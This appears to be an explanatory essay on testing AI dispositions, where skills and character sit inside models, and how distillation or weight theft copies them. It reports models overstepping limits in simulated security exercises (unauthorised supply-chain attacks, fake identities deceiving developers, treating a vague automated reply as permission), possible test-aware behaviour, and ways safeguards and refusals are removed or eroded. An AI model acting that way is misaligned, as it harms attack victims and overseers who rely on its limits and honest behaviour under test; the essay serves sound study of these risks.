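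Refusals also need interpretation. A refusal from a commercial service may come from the model's training or from a filter around it. A refusal rate on hacking tasks also doesn't show whether the model is turning away criminals or their victims. Axios reports that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because it had run into guardrails on leading American models. To measure the disposition properly, a tester would give Opus 4.7 the same task while varying the user and the evidence of permission, and see whether it refused the right people.

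### Unauthorised attacks in a simulation

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models stay within the limits of an assignment. AISI placed the models in a simulated security exercise, with their hacking classifiers off, and watched for attacks on targets outside the permitted area. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

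These are rates of completed attacks, so they combine willingness with skill. Suppose that Astra attempted an attack in 36.5% of runs and succeeded in 80% of its attempts, which gives the observed 29.2%. Several very different versions of Sol would produce the observed 6.3%. (The attempt and success rates here are invented.)

| Sol's attempt rate | Sol's success rate when it tried | Sol compared with Astra |
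|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 80% | Equally skilled, much less willing |
| 36.5% | 17.3% | Equally willing, much less skilled |
| 63% | 10% | More willing, far less skilled |

We can be certain only that Astra attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of the runs and Sol in at least 6.3%. In the December test, Astra always succeeded at an authorised task and Sol always failed, so a large difference in skill is plausible. But that was a different task, so we can't simply put its success rates in the table.

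Some evidence does point to a difference in willingness. AISI found that Astra more often engaged in unauthorised activities, including using fake identities to deceive developers, and some of these activities don't require the ability to complete an attack. But "more willing" is too simple a description, because Astra also often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

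OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face break-in, which its own agents had carried out, to see whether a model exceeds its limits when it faces a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without safeguards and Astra never did. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but both tests could be accurate, because they put the models in different situations and a disposition can vary with the situation. OpenAI also knew about the break-in before it released Astra, so it may have trained this particular behaviour out and left related ones in place. AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide for testers, but warns that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

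A tester could separate skill from willingness by having both models carry out the same simulated attack as an authorised exercise. The tester would then estimate how often each model attempted the original attack by dividing its completion rate in the original simulation by its success rate in the authorised one. If Astra succeeded in 95% of authorised runs and Sol in 20%, both estimated attempt rates would be about 31%, and skill would explain nearly the whole gap in completion rates. If both succeeded in 95%, the estimates would be about 31% for Astra and 7% for Sol, and the gap would come from willingness. This assumes that a model works equally well with and without permission, which may be false if it hesitates or stops to ask.

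The tester could also count every run in which a model took a first forbidden step, even if it got no further. Even a first step takes some skill, because the model has to notice that the route exists. Making the route obvious and easy would reduce the skill needed, but it might also tempt the model more. AISI has already varied one incentive by listing in the instructions the local systems the models could attack and ruling out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. In a further experiment, the tester could answer Astra's requests for permission with a clear no. If the attacks then stopped, Astra's main fault would be reading too much into vague replies.

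None of this rules out that Astra noticed the environment was simulated and acted differently because of it, which AISI calls the main limitation of its results. Testers could vary how realistic the simulation looks, but they can't safely run the final comparison on real targets.

### What benchmarks and red-teaming leave out

Voudouris and colleagues think the standard methods would fail even without cheating or refusals. A benchmark reports a model's average score on a fixed set of tasks, while in red-teaming, people try to provoke bad behaviour. Neither method specifies which features of the situation cause the result. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea with eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to score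 higher, but the number has no unit and would change with a different set of indicators.

Red-teaming has a similar weakness. A successful provocation proves that the behaviour is possible, but doesn't show how close the model comes to it in ordinary use. With both methods, it is also often unclear what the tester is measuring, since a score may reflect the model, its filters, its tools or the people using it. In studies of how much AI helps people carry out a dangerous task, the result may depend more on the people than on the model. Many benchmarks also have more basic flaws. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which nearly half were meant to measure something with a disputed or missing definition, and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons.

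More advanced statistics don't solve the problem by themselves. In the simplest form of item response theory, a method from educational testing, the chance that a model with ability a answers a question of difficulty b is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. In most AI testing, both numbers come from the same record of right and wrong answers. "Difficult" then means only that many models failed the question, and a model's estimated ability can shift when other models join the comparison.

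Their alternative has four steps. The tester decides exactly which system to measure, proposes which features of the situation affect the behaviour, puts those features on a scale before running the test, and then varies them to see how the probability of the behaviour changes. They call this programme "tractable" but admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features matter for AI systems.

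The claim is reasonable for capabilities. A tester can count the steps in an arithmetic problem without consulting a model, and METR bases its task lengths on human working times, which also don't depend on how well models perform. Dispositions are harder because nobody has a natural unit for how justified a request seems or how closely a model thinks someone is watching it. The number of combinations of such features also grows quickly. Five features with four levels each make 1,024 situations, and running each one 100 times would cost about $17 million at $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's December test. Shorter tests would be far cheaper, and a tester could sample the combinations, but measuring rare behaviour would still take many runs. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs with no violations to be 95% confident that the true rate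 is below one in 10,000.

So the full programme is impractical for most dispositions, but testers can do parts of it now. They can state which system they are measuring, record attempts separately from successes, and change one incentive at a time, as AISI did with its instructions.

The most ambitious part of the proposal is a way to predict behaviour that is too dangerous to test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how a model responds in safe situations that share the relevant features and extrapolating from there, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This may work for a capability if the safe and dangerous tasks require the same skills. It is much riskier for a disposition because a model, unlike a material, may be able to recognise a test. If it recognised every safe situation as a test, it could behave well in all of them, and the tester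 would extrapolate that behaviour to a real situation where it might not hold.

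## Where skills and character sit inside a trained model

A model's behaviour can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested, so researchers also study the numbers inside it. If skills depended on one set of numbers and character on another, researchers could change either without affecting the other.

### One simulator, many characters

The persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out in February 2026, gives one reason to expect such a division. A base model has to be able to multiply to predict the next line of a worked multiplication. If a story has Linda asking David for a job reference while he secretly wants the same job, predicting what comes next takes some idea of what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining therefore gives a model both skills and many characters, or personas, from real people to robots in films.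 Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this theory, the model is like an author, and users talk to the Assistant, a character in its story.

Each training example then serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like. A programmer who slips a security hole into someone's code is probably careless or malicious, but one who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. Models seem to learn this way. Training them on unrequested insecure code makes them behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Adding an explicit request to the same examples prevents it. The characters also seem to come from pretraining. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal,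 but it is a common example in writing about dangerous AI.

If skills belong to the author and not to the Assistant, other characters can use them too. A model that switched from playing a chemistry teacher to playing a poisoner would keep the same knowledge of chemistry. Anthropic uses the same division to explain strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. On its account, the Assistant's intentions are human-like, but the underlying model limits how well the Assistant can carry them out.

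A character may still affect which skills appear. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be truthful, even though the model still contained the Olympic results. A tester who saw only Bob would underestimate the model's knowledge.

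The theory is also less clear about skills that a model first learns in post-training, while answering as the Assistant. It is uncertain how many such skills there are. Anthropic cites one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out skills the model already has. But it also cites a study in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. A researcher could teach a model a new skill only in the Assistant's answers, then test whether the model can use that skill when writing as a villain in a story.

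### What might lie behind the Assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open whether all of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters it plays. In a popular rival picture, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, with aims of its own. The Assistant is a friendly mask that the creature could drop in unfamiliar situations. Critics who take this picture seriously think that post-training may have improved only the mask, and that even perfect knowledge of the Assistant's character wouldn't let us predict what the model will do.

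At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character the model plays. If a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to change characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would have engagement as a goal, but the model as a whole would behave as if it did. Replacing one character with a better one would not remove that disposition.

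The evidence rules out only two extremes: that the model is an agent with its own agenda, and that it has no preferences except when writing the Assistant's lines. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model might. An agent with its own agenda would presumably have shown some sign of it outside conversations. But a second experiment is hard to reconcile with the other extreme. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin and promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if it lands heads and a request to help poison a water supply if it lands tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically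 gave the two about equal chances. The model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may influence everything it writes.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a hidden agent more directly. They had two open-weight models choose between pairs of tasks while playing different characters, and searched the models' internal activity for signs of what each character preferred. If there were one agent behind every character, it might have shifted all the characters' preferences in the same direction. They found no clear shift. However, most of the characters came from instructions in the prompt, and a hidden agent might care about things that choices between everyday tasks don't reveal.

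Longer post-training could change where skills and character sit in a model. Reinforcement learning can produce agency by itself, as shown by programs that learned chess and Go from nothing and became goal-directed without human characters to imitate. Anthropic expects models to reuse existing characters to some extent, because adapting them is easier than building an agent from scratch. Its researchers did not notice the theory becoming less useful as post-training grew in 2025, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement.

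### Finding a trait in the model's activity

The weights stay fixed while a model is in use, but each piece of text also produces temporary numbers, its activations, which the model's layers update in turn. One can treat the activations at a given layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used this space to find "persona vectors", directions that correspond to traits such as flattery. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the method. The researcher prompts a model to show the trait and records its activations, then prompts it to suppress the trait and records them again. Subtracting one average from the other gives the vector:

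v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose there were only two dimensions, and the average activations were (6, 5) for flattering answers and (3, 1) for answers without flattery. The vector v would be the difference, (3, 4). To monitor a new answer, the researcher measures how far its activations lie along v by multiplying matching numbers, adding the products and dividing by the length of v, which is 5. The flattering average has a reading of 7.6 and the other has a reading of 2.6. An answer with activations (5, 5) has a reading of 7, so it is probably flattering. To shift the trait, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of v while the model is writing. Subtracting v once moves (5, 5) to (2, 1) and lowers the reading to 2.

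The example also shows how changing a model's character could damage a skill. If arithmetic depended on the first number alone, subtracting v would cut that number from 5 to 2. If it depended on a direction at right angles to v, such as (4, −3), the reading along that direction would stay at 1. The skill might still suffer, because later layers can combine the two directions in complicated ways.

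Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and making things up in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested four other traits, including humour and apathy. Several of the vectors moved together when the researchers trained the models further, so they did not behave like independent controls.

### What a change of character does to skill

*The Geometry of Persona* (2025) makes the boldest claim about these methods, describing personality as a "plug-in" that can be added or removed mathematically. It argues that changing the personality vectors did not destroy a model's grammar or logic. But a model can keep its grammar and still get worse at difficult work, so the claim needs evidence from skill tests.

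*PERSONA* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, stayed the same or rose slightly under its steering method. But the method sets the steering strength automatically, and on MMLU it applied almost none. The stable MMLU score therefore shows that the method can avoid steering when it isn't needed, not that the model would have kept its knowledge with a different personality.

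A better test comes from *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), which compared Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with and without assigned personas. On reasoning tests, personas changed accuracy most in the 7B model and hardly at all in the 14B model. The study suggests that personas affect reasoning less as models grow, which would support separability. However, the trend was not steady, and a 14B model is small by current standards.

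Strong steering can also make a model's answers less coherent. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering models away from unwanted traits while they were in use left at least 89% of answers coherent, except when a Llama model was steered hard against making things up, where coherence fell to 40%. Applying the vector during training instead kept coherence steady but only partly suppressed the trait. Coherence is a much less demanding test than skill, and each result comes from a single run. The vectors also partly overlapped with the models' tendency to refuse requests, so adjusting one disposition may unintentionally alter another.

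Some traits may resist adjustment altogether. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that steering mostly amplified departures from a model's trained defaults, and that traits natural to the model acted as anchors when the researchers combined traits. It concluded that persona vectors are better understood as a description of what training produced than as controls for adjusting traits.

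### The Assistant's place among the characters

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They asked three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer questions as each of 275 characters, from an analyst to a ghost. For each model, they averaged the activations for each character, which gave 275 points. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on.

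Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the main direction, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis, ran from characters resembling the trained Assistant, such as teachers and librarians, to ghosts and demons. Steering base models along this axis made them favour helpful human characters, so at least part of the axis existed before post-training, as the persona selection model predicts.

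Lu and colleagues call a model's position on the axis "somewhat fragile". In one conversation, they gradually prompted Qwen to attend to its own experience, and it moved away from the Assistant end until it claimed to be conscious. These claims disappeared when the researchers pushed Qwen's activations back whenever the activations passed a set limit.

Beckmann and Butlin took a similar conversation and edited only the activations that the model had stored from its own earlier replies. They asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The experiment was small, preliminary and limited to one model, but it shows that the weights alone don't determine which character a user meets, because the same weights and the same visible conversation produced two different characters.

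### Looking for skills in the same way

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the subtraction method to skills. Their "Master Key Hypothesis" is that a capability corresponds to a direction in a small part of a model's activation space, and that a linear map can carry this direction into another model. To find the direction, they record a source model's activations with and without the capability and take the difference. They then give the same questions to the source and target models, reduce each model's activations to their main dimensions, and calculate the linear map that best converts the source's activations into the target's. Finally, they pass the direction through the map and add the result to the target's activations while it runs, leaving its weights unchanged.

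| What they transferred | Test | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, Qwen1.5 14B to 7B | MATH | 8.0% | 20.1% | 17.9% if prompted to reason in steps |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 2 2B to 9B | GSM8K | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% if prompted |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 2 9B to 2B | GSM8K | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% if prompted |
| Mathematical reasoning, Qwen3 4B to 14B | AGIEval Math | 61.1% | 71.3% | 67.8% for the post-trained 14B model |
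| Mathematical reasoning, Qwen3 14B to 4B | AGIEval Math | 52.3% | 49.5% | 75.6% for the post-trained 4B model |

Some of these gains are very large, but the step-by-step results are close to what a simple instruction achieves. The small Gemma model gained little from either the method or the instruction. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method draws out skills the target model already has and can't supply missing ones. In the last row, the method slightly lowered the score, though another version raised it to 58.9%.

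They also use "capability" and "behaviour" interchangeably, although the two can differ. A model that can reason in steps but answers at once unless told otherwise has the skill but not the habit. The transferred direction made the target model write longer answers and begin them with a narrower range of words. It may therefore have transferred a disposition to use a skill that was already in the target's weights.

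In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) moved weights between models. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generalist, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was built on the same base but had become better at mathematics and worse at science in many languages. They gave both models the same questions and looked for the channels (single numbers in the output of a layer) where their activations differed most. The largest differences occurred in a small share of channels, so for each combination of subject and language, they took the top 1% as the channels for that ability.

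They describe these channels as largely disentangled, but the overlaps only partly support this. Mathematics and science shared 67.6% of their channels in English and 80.9% in Arabic, while mathematics in English and mathematics in Arabic shared only 25.3%. The method therefore separated languages much better than subjects. Even 25% is far from complete separation, since two random sets of this size would share about 1%.

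Copying part of the generalist's weights for the science channels into the mathematics model altered 4.73% of its weights. Its average science score in nine languages rose from 12.3 to 16.0, while its mathematics score fell slightly, from 88.2 to 87.4. The generalist scored 25.5 in science, so the transfer closed only about 28% of the gap. Older merging methods raised the science score to 13.4 at most. Brief extra training raised it to 19.2 but lowered the mathematics score to 85.0. Jin and colleagues note that they mainly studied models with a common base, and it is unclear whether the method would work between unrelated models.

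The tests in both studies measured reasoning, so they can't show whether any of the source model's character transferred with its skill. This matters especially for the copied channels, because the generalist and the mathematics model probably differ in habits as well as knowledge, and a method that selects whatever differs most can't separate the two kinds of difference.

### Whether a direction is a separate part

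Prediction alone is weak evidence that a direction is a separate part of a model, because the direction might only be correlated with the trait. Steering is better evidence because it shows that changing the direction changes the behaviour. But a direction can control a behaviour without producing it, as a thermostat controls the heat that a boiler produces. Beckmann and Butlin think persona vectors work in roughly this way. A vector selects among many lines of reasoning that the weights already contain, and different characters may share most of the machinery that carries out the reasoning. This would explain why steering works in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, where the line of reasoning has already been selected.

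Experiments on preferences by Gilg and colleagues support this view. The researchers found a direction that predicted which tasks the Assistant would choose. In Gemma-3-27B, adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The same direction also influenced the choices of other characters, including an evil one whose preferences were slightly opposed to the Assistant's. Benign tasks scored higher on the direction than harmful ones when the Assistant was active, and harmful tasks scored higher when the evil character was active. Adding the direction in open conversation could make the evil character more evil, but it did not measurably do so to the Assistant. The direction's effect therefore depends on which character is active, so it doesn't contain a fixed set of values.

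Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that each tracked preferences, so none of them is the single place where preferences sit. Steering also failed on the larger model they tested, Qwen-3.5-122B. In that model, a direction trained on the Assistant barely predicted the preferences of a version that further training had made sadistic, and a direction trained on the sadistic version barely predicted the Assistant's. Characters created by prompting may share more machinery than characters created by retraining.

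Skills and character can also be hard to separate. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted vectors for eight reasoning roles, such as solver, verifier and planner, and found that they overlapped, with solver and verifier pointing in nearly the same direction. Checking one's work is partly a skill and partly a habit, so the verifier vector may contain both. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) isolates the weights that matter most to a persona and discards others. The remaining network still writes fluently in character, so it must also contain a good deal of language skill.

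To show convincingly that skills and character are separate parts of a model, researchers would have to change a trait substantially without affecting difficult skills, and change a skill substantially without affecting the trait, under several different characters. The steering studies attempt the first, mostly with small changes and easy tests. However, someone who only wants the same skills under a different character needs a reliable way to switch between characters, even if the parts aren't separate.

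Philosophers disagree about what such a switch does to the model's identity. Beckmann and Butlin compare it with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. Most people would say that Gage survived with a new character. If a mind is the model as it runs in one conversation, it likewise survives with a new character when the model drifts away from the Assistant midway. If a mind lasts only as long as one character is active, the drift produces a new individual that takes over the old one's skills and record of the conversation. On a third view, each character's mind is the machinery that produces that character in every conversation, so two minds in one model could share many skills. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views, but the choice affects what a safety test can show, because testing the Assistant gives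 evidence about one character and the same weights can produce others.

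## Copying a model's skills through its weights or its outputs

Someone can copy a model's skills and character without knowing where in the model either is stored. A thief who takes all the weights gets everything the model learned in training. A rival who can only ask the model questions has to train another model on the answers, and that model may pick up some of the original's abilities and habits but miss others.

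### Copying the weights

A copy of a model's weights contains the same numbers, so it has the same skills and trained character as the original. In the same situation, it is just as likely to refuse a request or admit a mistake.

However, the thief usually runs the copy without the developer's safeguards, and can also drop the standing instructions that the developer placed before each conversation. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for help with a certain crime, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers it does write. Paying customers then get help with 1% of these requests, but the thief immediately gets help with 10%, although the model's character is the same.

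Anyone who holds a model's weights, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can remove the refusals that its developer trained into it. The developer can't close the new holder's account, correct a fault in their copy or withdraw it. A well-meaning holder may not want to change the model's character, and in that case it may be the only protection left.

Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months for hacking, but it varies by skill. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is far behind the leading American models. Once an open model matches a closed one in a dangerous skill, the closed model's safeguards no longer limit who has access to that skill.

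A developer can also combine the two ways of copying by training a model on Claude's answers and then publishing the weights. People who never had access to Claude can then use whatever the model learned from those answers. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of some Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

### Learning from the answers

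Distillation has four steps: choosing the prompts, collecting the teacher's answers, filtering them and training the student.

The prompts can look ordinary. In one that Anthropic gives as typical, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic says it became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

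After collecting the answers, the rival discards the bad ones. If the prompts asked for computer programs, it can run each program and keep only those that work. It then trains the student to make the remaining answers more probable. For each word in an answer, the training algorithm calculates

loss = −log q

where q is the probability that the student gave to that word, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. If the student gave the teacher's next word a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). When the probability reaches 80%, the loss is 0.22. Repeated over millions of answers, this makes the student write more as the teacher did.

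A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities that the teacher assigned to words it didn't output. If the teacher gave one word 60% and another 30%, the student learns that both were reasonable. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to train on text alone because they couldn't access the probabilities from their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini.

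The choice of prompts largely decides which parts of the teacher's character the student has a chance to learn. Suppose a rival collects a million answers about code, and the teacher refuses one request in 5,000 because it looks like an attempt to write a virus. The dataset contains 200 refusals, or 0.02% of the total. If the rival then keeps only programs that run correctly, it throws out all 200, since a refusal contains no program. Another rival collects a million answers to questions from the public, of which 1% are harmful. If the teacher refuses 95% of those, this dataset contains 9,500 refusals. (All these numbers are invented.)

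A coding dataset still shows much of the teacher's character. In a long programming task, the teacher may repeatedly show whether it checks before deleting a file, mentions a weakness in its own work or takes a shortcut to pass a test. But filtering the dataset also changes which of these habits remain in it. If the teacher can't finish 50,000 of the million tasks and says so each time, a rival who keeps only working programs will probably discard most of those reports, and the student will see almost no examples of how to admit failure.

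A rival can use a teacher model in other ways, which probably pass on different amounts of the teacher's character. According to Anthropic, some developers wanted Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A student that practises on such tasks learns from its own attempts and may never imitate Claude's answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a student rewarded for high grades could learn to produce whatever Claude tends to approve of. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. In that case, DeepSeek would have been using Claude's writing skill to give its models a disposition that Anthropic had not intended Claude to teach.

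### The campaigns that Anthropic alleges

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

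In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, of running a distillation campaign against Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told American senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

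Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the developers as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gives counts for several of them.

| Developer | Anthropic's account | Exchanges | What the developer allegedly collected |
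|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades and replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, vision and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, to train Qwen models |
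| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, and answers to its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July | Answers to its own customers' requests |
| Z.ai | September | Over 3.4 million, June and July | Reasoning, to train GLM models |

The June and September counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so we can't add them. They may also cover different groups of accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports just over 3,500 fraudulent accounts in the September case, all using the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning.

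These totals also don't measure how much any student learned. An exchange might teach it a new method or repeat something it already knew. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research model design, so not all of the use was distillation. To measure how much Claude's answers contributed, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them.

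According to Infobae, Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 requests to Claude in secret over ten days and showed the answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi. Requests from real customers cover far more subjects than prompts written to extract coding skill, and they would probably include some that Claude refused. A model trained on these answers would therefore learn from a broader sample of Claude's character. The practice could also mislead anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service, because they would be testing Claude's skills and refusals whenever a request was forwarded.

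Safeguards may affect which skills a rival can copy. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, a more advanced Claude model, but found its defences harder to get past and switched to Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it saw no attempts against its Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview models, which the public can't use.

Outsiders can't check most of these claims because the evidence is largely Anthropic's own records. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses and request details, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors. According to Exame, American agencies including the FBI and the NSA later named six Chinese companies that they say have systematically extracted American models' capabilities since 2024. The agencies' statement supports the general accusation, but it isn't fully independent if they relied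 on information from the American companies.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation against Alibaba for the Chinese state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's questions by the time of the report. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and notes that distillation is common in the industry. Neither point contradicts Anthropic's description of the fake accounts. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate, but objects to a competitor using it covertly and without permission.

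Anthropic has a lot to gain from the accusation. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company was asking Congress for stricter export controls as it prepared for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion. The publicity could also hurt it, since investors may wonder how long it can stay profitable if rivals can copy its models so cheaply. Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026). The settlement is relevant to how much sympathy its complaint about copying deserves, but not to whether copied models are less safe.

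### Whether refusals survive

Anthropic says copied models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards," which helps its case for tighter controls. Its filters run on its own servers and aren't copied with the model, but it is unclear whether trained refusals carry over.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, and its developer, Z.ai, is among those accused of distillation. But we can't tell from this result what effect distillation had, because Z.ai also chose the rest of the model's training and could have added refusals then.

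*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested a case where any loss is easier to trace. It took small models that already refused harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using a dataset of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The training text included the usual chat markers, which show where each speaker's turn begins, in some runs but not in others. It also trained the small models on the dataset's own reference answers, without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully on two standard tests.

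| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
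| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in chat format made every student more compliant with harmful requests, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Training without a teacher had nearly the same effect in four of the six comparisons, so much of the increase seems to come from further training of any kind rather than from distillation. The teacher made a clear difference only on HarmBench, for the Llama and Gemma students.

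The size of the loss also depended on formatting, which has nothing to do with ethics. With plain text, the Qwen student hardly changed, and the Gemma student lost much less than it did with chat markers. The study attributes the loss more to the student's format than to the teacher's, but its figures suggest that the combination matters. Harmful compliance rose by at most 2.3 percentage points when only one of the two models used the chat format, and by up to 35.3 points when both did.

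This experiment measured whether a student keeps its own refusals. A base model has few dependable refusals to lose, so for a rival that starts from one, the question is whether the student can learn them from the teacher. In principle, the rival could ask the teacher harmful questions and train the student on the teacher's refusals.

Zhang and colleagues tried this, and it backfired. They gave o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, most of them designed to provoke harmful answers, and trained three student models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. Attempts to get a harmful answer from o1-mini had succeeded only 3.1% of the time.

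| Student | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Mathematics score before | Mathematics score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

The small increase for Llama was not statistically significant, but the other two were. All three students also became worse at school mathematics, so the attempt to copy restraint reduced their skill without making them safer. Larger students also gave harmful answers more often after the same training. The rate rose by 6.8 percentage points for a Gemma model with 12 billion weights and by 0.9 points for a Qwen model with 14 billion.

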